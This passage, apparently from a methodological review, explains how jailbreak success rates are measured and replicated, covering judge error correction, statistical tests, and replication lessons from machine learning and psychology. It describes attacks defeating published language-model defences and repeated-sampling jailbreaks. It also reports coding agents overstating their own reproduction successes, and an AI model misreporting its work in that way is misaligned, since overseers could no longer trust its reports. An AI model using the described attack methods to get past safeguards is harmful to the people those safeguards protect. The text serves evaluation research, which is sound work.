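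They also repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on Llama 2. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% under most decoding settings, so the settings had little effect by themselves. The ASR rose when they counted the best of many varied responses. In another test, drawing 50 responses to each unaltered request at a high temperature gave an ASR of 83%, close to the 88% that a published comparison reported for its best attack on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. A new attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request, but many papers compare it with only one.

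Results can be inaccurate because of the requests as well as the judge. The 88% came from the 160 questions used in JailbreakRadar, which include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were fine to answer. Without any attack, the published comparison had counted harmful answers to between 31% (Llama 2) and 52% (Vicuna) of the 160 questions. Those rates probably reflect the questions as well as the models.

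### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can work back from the observed ASR to the true one. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful responses, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The judge flags $t\theta$ of all responses correctly and $f(1-\theta)$ by mistake, so the observed rate is

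$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (t - f)\,\theta.$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}.$$

Suppose the observed ASR is 20%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 10% of harmless ones. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.125.$$

Of 800 responses, 100 are harmful and 700 are harmless. The judge correctly flags 90 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 70 of the harmless ones, for a total of 160, or 20% of all responses.

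*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The correction can raise an ASR as well as lower it. The judge in the example overstates true rates below 50% and understates those above it, so an observed 84% would correspond to a true 92.5%.

By the same arithmetic, a judge's agreement with people can mislead. GPT-4 reached its 88% agreement on 100 responses, about half of which were jailbreaks. If a judge misclassifies 12% of harmful responses and 12% of harmless ones, and the model under test gives harmful answers to only 2% of requests, the observed ASR would be about 13.5%, nearly seven times the true rate. False alarms matter most for the safest models, because nearly all of their responses are harmless.

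In practice, researchers have to estimate $t$ and $f$ from a sample of responses that people have labelled. With $n$ test responses and separate labelled samples of $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}\right].$$

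With 100 test responses and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the 12.5% estimate in the example has a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, especially when $t$ and $f$ are close. If they are equal, the judge's labels contain no information about harm, so no correction is possible.

### When the error rates differ

The correction must use the judge's error rates on the responses being tested, which can vary with the attack or the model. Suppose a second attack also has a true success rate of 12.5% but produces odd, rambling responses, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones instead of 10%. The observed ASR is then 37.5%. Correcting it with the first attack's error rates gives 34%, so two equally effective attacks appear to be 22 points apart.

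A judge can be equally accurate on two models with the same true attack success rate (ASR) and still produce different measured ASRs for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's responses are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For one model, it catches 76% of harmful responses and flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives an ASR of 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and flags 30%, which gives an ASR of 60%.

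Human labels suggest that such differences are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 responses from five attacks and four models that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper reverses the shares, giving 78% as harmful.) Four other judges graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses and did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which had matched human labels well in 2024, correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

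These figures overstate how badly judges perform on ordinary responses. The sample left out every response that the StrongREJECT judge rated safe, including all the obvious refusals, so it consists largely of hard cases. The labellers also used a different standard from Souly and colleagues, counting a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. But an attack that keeps sampling responses until the judge flags one as harmful will often stop at a hard case like these.

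One such attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after. The correction multiplied the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back harmful responses the judge missed. In the example with 800 responses, precision is 90 out of 160, and the corrected ASR is 11.25% instead of the actual 12.5% because the judge missed ten harmful responses. Adding more judges is not a reliable fix either, since on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong answer.

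The correction can give an impossible result when the judge's error rates come from the wrong responses. On the MLCommons benchmark, applying it with the judge's published rates ($t = 0.836$ and $f = 0.379$) changes the average unsafe rate under attack to −42%.

The labelled responses came from only 15 requests and included none from two of the benchmark's attacks. Maple and colleagues noticed that the labels seemed to depend more on which model wrote the response than on who labelled it, and they plan to draw the next labelled set from more models.

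Maple and colleagues argue that grading each model relative to a reference model cancels part of the judge's error. This works for rankings if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, but the grades depend on ratios. Suppose the reference model's true unsafe rate is 10% and another model's is 40%, four times as high, which should earn the grade Poor. With the published error rates, the measured rates would be about 42% and 56%. The ratio drops to 1.3, and the model is graded Good. A lower false-alarm rate would distort the ratio less, but any false alarms pull it towards 1.

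Lee and colleagues prefer the correction to rival methods because it can stay unbiased when the labelled sample and the test set differ only in their share of harmful responses. If the judge makes more mistakes on the test set, researchers need new labels. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, because even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead in a close comparison.

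## How large a difference between two results means disagreement

If a paper reports that an attack works on 80% of 50 requests, and a second team reruns it and gets 70%, the results differ by five requests. It helps to calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce before looking for a patched model or a faulty judge.

### The basic case

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the requests in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the team could have used. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on that larger set. If a share $p$ of $n$ requests succeeds, it is

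$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 80% on 50 requests, this gives 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 11 points either way, so it runs from 69% to 91%. A second, independent result has an error of its own, and the two combine as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}.$$

With both rates near 80%, the combined standard error is 8 points, so the results have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A drop from 80% to 70% is well within that range. Lowering that threshold to 8 points takes four times as many requests.

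The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't mean the two results agree. If the true rate had fallen from 80% to 70%, two tests with 50 requests each would miss the change about four times in five.

The formula is less reliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred requests. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain, but an exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as low as 93%. For 40 successes out of 50, the Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, runs from 67% to 89%, which is close to the range the formula gives.

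The requests also need to be independent. A team that disguises each of 50 requests in ten ways has 500 responses but still only 50 independent requests. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### Errors that more requests do not reduce

With one response per request, $p(1-p)$ already covers two kinds of variation: some requests are easier than others, and a model can answer the same request differently each time. It leaves out the judge, the training run and the model version. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for adding up such errors. A simplified version, with extra terms for training runs and model versions, is

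$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma_{QJ}^2}{nJ}}_{\text{shrink with more requests}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}}_{\text{do not}}.$$

There are $n$ requests, $K$ responses to each, $J$ judges, $T$ training runs and $V$ model versions. The variances on the left come from differences between requests ($\sigma_Q^2$), differences between responses to the same request ($\sigma_R^2$), and judges' disagreements about particular requests ($\sigma_{QJ}^2$). Those on the right come from differences between judges in overall strictness ($\sigma_J^2$), between training runs ($\sigma_T^2$), and between model versions ($\sigma_V^2$).

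Suppose the true rate is 80% and training runs with the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing one run on 50 requests gives a standard error of 6.4 points. Testing it on 5,000 requests reduces the standard error only to 3.1 points, nearly all of it from variation between training runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that this variation doesn't average out over more questions because a new training seed can shift the answers to many questions together, whereas a new sampling seed affects each question separately.

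Which terms belong in the sum depends on the claim. The version term is needed for a claim about "current models" but not for one about a single snapshot, and testing only one model does not reduce it.

Messing estimated several of these terms for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, using three judge models and 141 responses. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Differences between the responses made up only 20.8%. Three judges are too few for a precise estimate of how much judges vary, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of them.

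Ignoring these terms matters more as tests get larger. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals using one judge model and one wording of its instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings, because more data had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

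Repeating the training has limits too. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five tasks such as image classification. If each of $k$ runs has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between runs is $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

As $k$ grows, the variance of the mean of $k$ correlated runs approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ rather than zero. In their experiments, the runs were correlated because they shared one set of tuned training settings. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model have a similar problem. Chang and colleagues found that the resulting models are vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, so testing ten training seeds on one base model provides little evidence about another base model.

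Published error bars often cover only some of the sources of variation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, they reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. By that measure, four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were distinguishable. When Messing reanalysed the results and included the variation between tasks and between harnesses, none of the pairs were distinguishable.

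### Why reruns on the same requests need a paired comparison

The 16-point threshold assumes that the two teams drew their requests independently. A reproduction normally reuses the original requests, and part of the error then cancels, because a request that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. If $A$ and $B$ are the results of the two runs on the same request, the variance of the difference between the rates is

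$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

For yes-or-no labels, this depends only on the requests whose label changed. If $b$ requests succeed only in the first run and $c$ only in the second, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

An original study and its rerun might use the same 200 requests and report success rates of 80% and 72%. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference is 8 points with a margin of error of 8.3, so it could be chance. But if only 24 labels changed, 20 from success to failure and four from failure to success, a paired comparison gives a margin of 4.7 points, and the drop is clearly larger than chance would explain.

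This calculation needs the label for every request from both runs, so the percentages reported in two papers are not enough. This is a good reason to publish per-request results, as Chao and colleagues do in the JailbreakBench archive.

For a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, or 8 in a paired one, for the difference to count as disagreement. Pairing and averaging many answers to each question lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4 points. Wang used only data from tests with right and wrong answers, so the reduction could be different for jailbreak tests.

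### Two earlier results, tested

In Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks and reported that the new success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Whether that difference is large depends on how many requests each attack was tested on. The results table doesn't list that number, but the rates strongly suggest that it was often 50. Seventeen of the 30 new rates, and all 15 rates from the tests with altered agent teams, are even whole percentages, which is the pattern 50 requests would produce. Most of the other rates fit smaller totals, such as 43 out of 49 (87.8%), which is consistent with the coding agent's instructions to exclude failed calls from the calculation. Several of the JailbreakBench rates fit 32 requests.

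The average gap of 5.7 points is compatible with nearly perfect reproduction, but also with real errors of around 5 points per attack. If the original papers also used about 50 requests, chosen independently, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points even if every attack had been rebuilt perfectly. Only one attack, SATA-MLM, would then differ significantly from its published rate, and one or two out of 30 should do so by chance. If the published rates came from much larger tests, chance would explain only about 3.6 points, and about eight attacks would differ significantly. Chance would also explain less of the gap if both tests used the same requests.

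Fraser and colleagues got scores of 0.73 and 0.82 on 440 requests from two different training seeds. This 9-point gap is more than three times the unpaired standard error of 2.8 points, but the two scores are the lowest and highest of five seeds. Under the unpaired formula, five equally harmful models would differ by about 4.6 points from lowest to highest on average, and by more than 7.7 points one time in 20. The gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, which makes it less surprising.

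There is probably still a seed effect, but one smaller than 9 points. All the models answered the same requests, so chance differences should be smaller than the unpaired formula gives, and the scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero. Scoring each checkpoint several times would separate the seed effect from sampling noise.

### What counts as a successful replication

Researchers use several criteria for a successful replication, and one result can pass some and fail others, as SATA-MLM did when it went from 68% to 88% in the Jailbreak Foundry rerun. Its variant SATA-ELP went from 48% to 64.4%. The table assumes 50 independent requests for each rate.

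| Criterion | SATA-MLM result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction: it still beats SATA-ELP | Lead of 20 points, then 23.6 | Pass |
| Significance: the new lead is distinguishable from zero | 95% interval from 8 to 40 points | Pass |
| Overlap: the intervals for the old and new rates overlap | 55–81% and 79–97% | Pass |
| No significant difference between the old and new rates | Rise of 20 points, interval from 4 to 36 | Fail |
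| Equivalence: the rates differ by less than 10 points | Same interval, not within ±10 | Fail |

The claim that SATA-MLM is the stronger variant replicated, but SATA-MLM's reported success rate did not. A reader could therefore rely on the paper to choose between the two attacks, but not to estimate the danger from SATA-MLM.

The overlap criterion is too lenient, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant, as they do here. Significance depends on sample size, so a small rerun can miss a real effect and a huge one can confirm an effect too small to matter. Direction alone is a very weak test, because an attack with no real advantage would pass half the time.

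Equivalence is the best criterion for a reproduced rate, because it requires evidence that the results are close. Under the same assumption of 50 requests, the ISA attack's drop from 72% to 56% is not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a 3-point rise to a 35-point drop, so the comparison is inconclusive rather than evidence of equivalence. The margin, meaning the largest difference that still counts as equivalent, should depend on the decision at stake, and the team should set it before the rerun. Showing that two rates near 80% are within 5 points of each other takes about 490 independent requests per run, even if the measured rates are identical.

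To test whether one training method beats another, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating how often the first wins across paired training runs. They call the result significant if the 95% interval for that probability lies entirely above 50%, and meaningful if its upper end is also above 75%. In their simulations, comparing single runs found a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real ones. Their test reduced these errors to about 5% and 30%. The second condition is rather weak because an interval from 52% to 78% would pass it. The method also requires control over training, so it doesn't apply to a hosted model.

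### Dividing a fixed budget

If a team can afford $B = nK$ responses from one checkpoint, the error from requests and responses is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{B}.$$

The second term is the same however the team divides the budget, so the best choice is one response to each of as many different requests as possible. In an example from Miller, two models each answer 198 questions, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers to each question reduce this to 7.5 points. By the same formula, 1,980 different questions with one answer each would reduce it to 4.2 points.

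Sampling several responses per request is worthwhile when no more good requests are available, or when a rerun has to use the original set. It is also necessary when the attack itself makes several attempts. Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can turn variation between responses into variation between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce, so it is not a good substitute for sampling several responses.

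For a claim about a fine-tuning recipe, part of the budget should go to more training runs. Suppose again that the rate is 80% and runs differ by a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing one run on 2,200 requests gives a standard error of 3.1 points, while testing five runs on 440 different requests each gives 1.6 points. Both use the same number of responses, but the four extra runs cost money. Five runs are a sensible minimum for seeing the spread. For a close contest between two recipes, Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that their test needs 29 paired runs. To save money, they suggest tuning the settings once and then varying everything else. In one of their comparisons, 100 runs took 21 hours this way, compared with 1,070 hours with new tuning for every run.

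Part of the budget should also go to judges. In the AILuminate data, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. The full design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%. Judges can make the same mistakes, so a team should pay for human labels before adding a fourth judge.

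The best way to split the budget depends on variances that are unknown in advance. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies each factor, then spending on whichever factor contributes most to the error. For a fine-tuning study, that could mean training with three seeds and scoring each model on 100 requests with two judges before spending the rest of the budget.

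## What replication studies in machine learning found

Researchers in other areas of machine learning encountered most of these problems before safety researchers did. They have been retesting published work for years, and several traced a misleading result to the choice that produced it.

### Seeds and code in reinforcement learning

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied four algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The algorithms trained simulated robots to run, hop, walk or swim. In one test, the researchers ran the same algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed enough to look as if they came from different algorithms ($p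 = 0.0016$).

The two groups of five runs differed only by chance, so a paper that presented one group as a new method could have reported a significant improvement. The $p$-value shouldn't be taken too literally, because it comes from comparing whole learning curves, whose successive points are not independent. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs in half, and some of them will show a large difference. But small numbers of runs were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

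Differences in code could affect scores just as much. With the same main settings, three public versions of the TRPO algorithm scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. The versions differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the method for training one component. The third version would have been an easy baseline for a new algorithm to beat.

A program could also get a respectable score while failing at the task. On the swimming task, curling up and flailing could earn about 130 points, more than some of the algorithms averaged. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing the program's behaviour as well as its score. Similarly, when jailbreak researchers read the responses that keyword judges had counted as successes, they found that some were failures.

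### Weak baselines and leaked test data

Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph finds others of the same thing. Many papers reported more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained models with 14 methods on three image datasets. They used the same network for every method, tuned the settings without using the test images, and averaged the results of ten runs.

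Most of the reported progress disappeared on replication. With four trained models combined, the contrastive loss, an older method, had the highest accuracy of the 14 methods on bird photographs, at 68.1%. On the other two image sets, the best newer method beat it by three to four points.

Some of the low scores for the old method seem to come from a 2016 implementation that would have used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. Later papers copied the scores instead of running the method properly. One widely cited paper also started from a stronger network than its competitors, and most papers picked their best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set.

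A team that reran the experiments in one of these papers might well have reproduced the new method's published accuracy without noticing that the comparison was flawed. The comparison was similarly flawed in the jailbreak paper where the new attack got far more responses per request than GCG.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score is a mild form of *data leakage*, in which information from the test set gets into the training or tuning of a model. A more serious case would be putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets of a medical dataset. The model could then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

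*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects reviews that found leakage and related faults in many fields. The faults affected all 62 papers in a radiology review, all 17 in a satellite imaging review, and 48 of 71 in a clinical epidemiology review. Reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, so these rates are probably not typical. A result that depends on leakage will usually reproduce from the original code and data, because the rerun repeats the leak. Public sets of harmful requests carry the same risk, since a developer can train a model to refuse those requests without making it much safer on others.

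### Rebuilding 255 papers without their code

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). For most papers, success meant confirming at least 75% of the claims, though Raff used looser criteria for some, such as those with claims about speed. Raff mostly blamed the failures on unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings. Raff rarely suspected that the results were false, and the failures don't show that they were.

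Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their settings. Readability was the strongest predictor of success, but Raff measured it by how many readings it took to produce an implementation, so the measure partly depends on the outcome it predicts. Whether a paper's code had been released made no significant difference, but this is not evidence against releasing code, because Raff never used it.

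Raff also emailed the researchers behind 50 of the papers. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which someone replied, but only one of the 24 for which nobody did. The replies probably supplied missing details, but people who answer such emails may also write clearer papers. These results all come from one person's attempts, and someone with a different background might have reproduced different papers.

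### Defences that failed against new attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, such as a photograph of a cat with pixel changes too small to notice that the model labels as a truck. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, an attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

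Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The usual attack follows the *gradient*, the direction in which the error grows fastest.

A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. For example, it might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. Most tiny changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. The defence looks strong in a standard test, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, use that gradient to alter the image, and then try the image on the real system.

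*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three kinds of defence that interfere with gradients, and an attack technique for each. These techniques got past seven of the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

An *adaptive* attack is one designed for the defence under test. Testing with adaptive attacks later became standard, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated 13 more published defences whose developers had tried such attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks always need careful tuning to the defence. A team that has spent months building a defence may not be the best one to do that tuning.

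In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the high rates.

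The retesters chose which defences to attack, so these counts don't measure how often defences fail in general. The ICLR figure is the most informative of the three because it covers a group of defences that the conference had accepted.

The original numbers may all have been correct. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that a defence should withstand, and $a_0$ the attack in the original paper. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(a_0) \le \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

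The paper measures the success rate of the original attack, but a defence is robust only if every attack in $A$ has a low success rate. Even if the original attack succeeds on exactly 1% of requests in every rerun, another attack in $A$ may still succeed on 95%. Reproducing the 1% therefore can't confirm that the defence is robust, though a single strong attack can show that it isn't. The retests of safeguards against fine-tuning were based on the same reasoning.

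The refutation depends on what belongs in $A$. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence recommended only against prompts copied from the internet might still protect against those.

### What checklists and code policies changed

NeurIPS, a leading conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for its papers in 2019, and other conferences followed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check the documentation of 56,800 papers from five conferences. It found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

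The checklists may have had little to do with the improvement, because it began before they were introduced. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly trends before and after the checklists for seven items, such as code and dataset splits, at each of the five conferences. Progress was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Only the description of hardware improved faster at every conference, mainly because of a steep rise at NeurIPS.

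The study found no evidence that checklists helped, but it was a fairly weak test and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Sharing can't keep rising at the same speed once most papers do it, and the study had only two years of ICML data from after the conference introduced its checklist.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They calculated these figures from assumed success rates, without rerunning any papers. The assumed rates were 86% for papers with open code and data, based on six successes out of seven, and 33% for papers with open data only, based on five out of 15. With only seven papers in the first group, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

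The rates come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a replication study of 30 highly cited papers. Eight needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. Of the other 22, six reproduced fully and five partly. The 11 successes used to calculate the two rates must therefore include the partial ones, so the 64% is best read as the share of papers that would reproduce at least partly.

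A link to code also doesn't guarantee that the code produces the results. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. They could retrieve code for 87 papers, but there were only eight for which the agent found the code behind every result it traced. The agent also reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Human researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect and another 8.3% to be trivial.

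In 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv organised a challenge to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. There were about 16 claims per paper. Participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but reproduced only 266 papers (12%) in full.

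In another 23% of the papers, a team disputed at least one claim or reported that it was false. Some of these challenges held up, including one that found a flaw in a theorem about robustness, and some of the original researchers began making corrections. Other challenges were based on mistakes by the people rerunning the work. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

### How often AI agents succeed

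Recent models have scored near the maximum on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun released code that is known to work. Rebuilding a paper from scratch is harder. In early 2025, the best agent scored 21% on PaperBench, which tests this ability, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On a smaller set of papers, the agent scored 27% and humans scored 41%.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one try per paper for each agent. The researchers chose one important result from each paper in advance and decided how close an agent had to get to it. The table gives the best agent's success rate for each type of release.

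| Released with the paper | Papers | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 15% |

These figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. The figures also aren't directly comparable with Raff's 63.5%, because Raff used different criteria and could return to a paper many times, in one case over four and a half years.

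An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the paper. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses came from agents' mistakes and how many from differences in seeds or hardware.

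The agents' own reports were unreliable too. One agent reported 43 successes, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 10. Another reported 19, and the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor mostly agreed with human graders, so reading the logs is better than relying on the agent's own count.

Agents did much better at rebuilding the attacks in Jailbreak Foundry, most of which came close to their published success rates. An attack is often a fairly short program, and rebuilding it usually requires no training run. In RECLAIM, a run cost about $12 and a confirmed reproduction $66, which is low enough to make routine checks realistic.

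### When the model belongs to someone else

Most of these lessons apply to safety papers. Researchers should compare a new attack with a well-tuned older one, allowing both the same number of attempts, and someone other than the developers should try to break a new defence. Both tests are possible on a hosted model while it remains available.

Releasing code and data helps less with hosted models, because the provider keeps the most important component, the model itself. Raff found no link between a paper's age and the chance of reproducing it, in a study whose oldest paper was from 1984. Researchers can still run an old algorithm on a new computer, but they can't run a hosted model's snapshot after the provider withdraws it, even with good code and the authors' help.

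RECLAIM's success rates do not cover papers that needed a paid or closed service. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded 15 candidate papers for that reason. The same rule would exclude much of the jailbreak literature, which often uses hosted models as targets or judges.

Retests of defences are also harder to interpret on a hosted model, where an old attack may fail only because the provider has blocked the published prompts. A successful attack leaves more lasting evidence, because even after the model is withdrawn, one saved response that is clearly harmful is enough to refute a claim that the defence stopped every attack.

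## What replication studies in psychology found

Psychologists replicate a study by testing its claim on new participants, because they can't rerun the experiment on the same people in the same state, just as an outside tester can't rerun one on a withdrawn model. Three large projects, published in 2015, 2018 and 2026, confirmed between 36% and 54% of the results they retested, and the typical effect was at most half as large as originally reported.

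### One hundred studies, repeated once each

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the best-known project, in which 270 researchers repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. Teams chose from short lists, starting with the first 20 articles in each journal, which limited their freedom to pick easy targets. They normally repeated the last study in an article and named one key result before collecting data. They used the original materials where they could and asked the original researchers to review their plans. Few teams volunteered for studies that needed brain scanners or hard-to-find participants, so the 100 studies are not quite a random sample.

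Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive result, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when replicated. About 89 would have been expected to if all the original effects had been real and as large as reported. The average correlation, a measure of how strongly two things are related, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. One possible reason is that cognitive psychologists more often test each person under every condition, which makes comparisons more precise. Reusing the same requests in two jailbreak tests has the same benefit.

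### The dispute over the result

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the data were consistent with high reproducibility. Some replications differed greatly from the original studies. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Gilbert and colleagues counted a replication as successful if its result was statistically compatible with the original. By that standard, 59.7% succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the replication plan and 15.4% when they had not.

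Gilbert and colleagues (2016) also objected that the Open Science Collaboration tried to replicate each study only once, which they considered too few attempts. In an earlier project, 36 laboratories repeated the same set of studies, and 85% of the findings replicated when the researchers pooled the data. Only 34% of the individual attempts matched the original result.

Members of the replication project replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). They calculated that 78.5% of the results should have been compatible if sampling error were the only problem, but only 47.4% were. The researchers who ran the original studies had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues criticised. Researchers who doubted their own finding may also have been less willing to endorse a replication,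 which would explain the gap between 59.7% and 15.4% without any fault in the replication plans. Random differences in procedure should make effects larger about as often as smaller, yet 83% of the replications found a smaller effect.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that optimistic and pessimistic readings were both possible and that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this as agreement that there were no grounds for pessimism, but Anderson and colleagues had also concluded that optimism was not yet warranted. Lakens (2016) argued that nobody can know how many replication failures to expect by chance.

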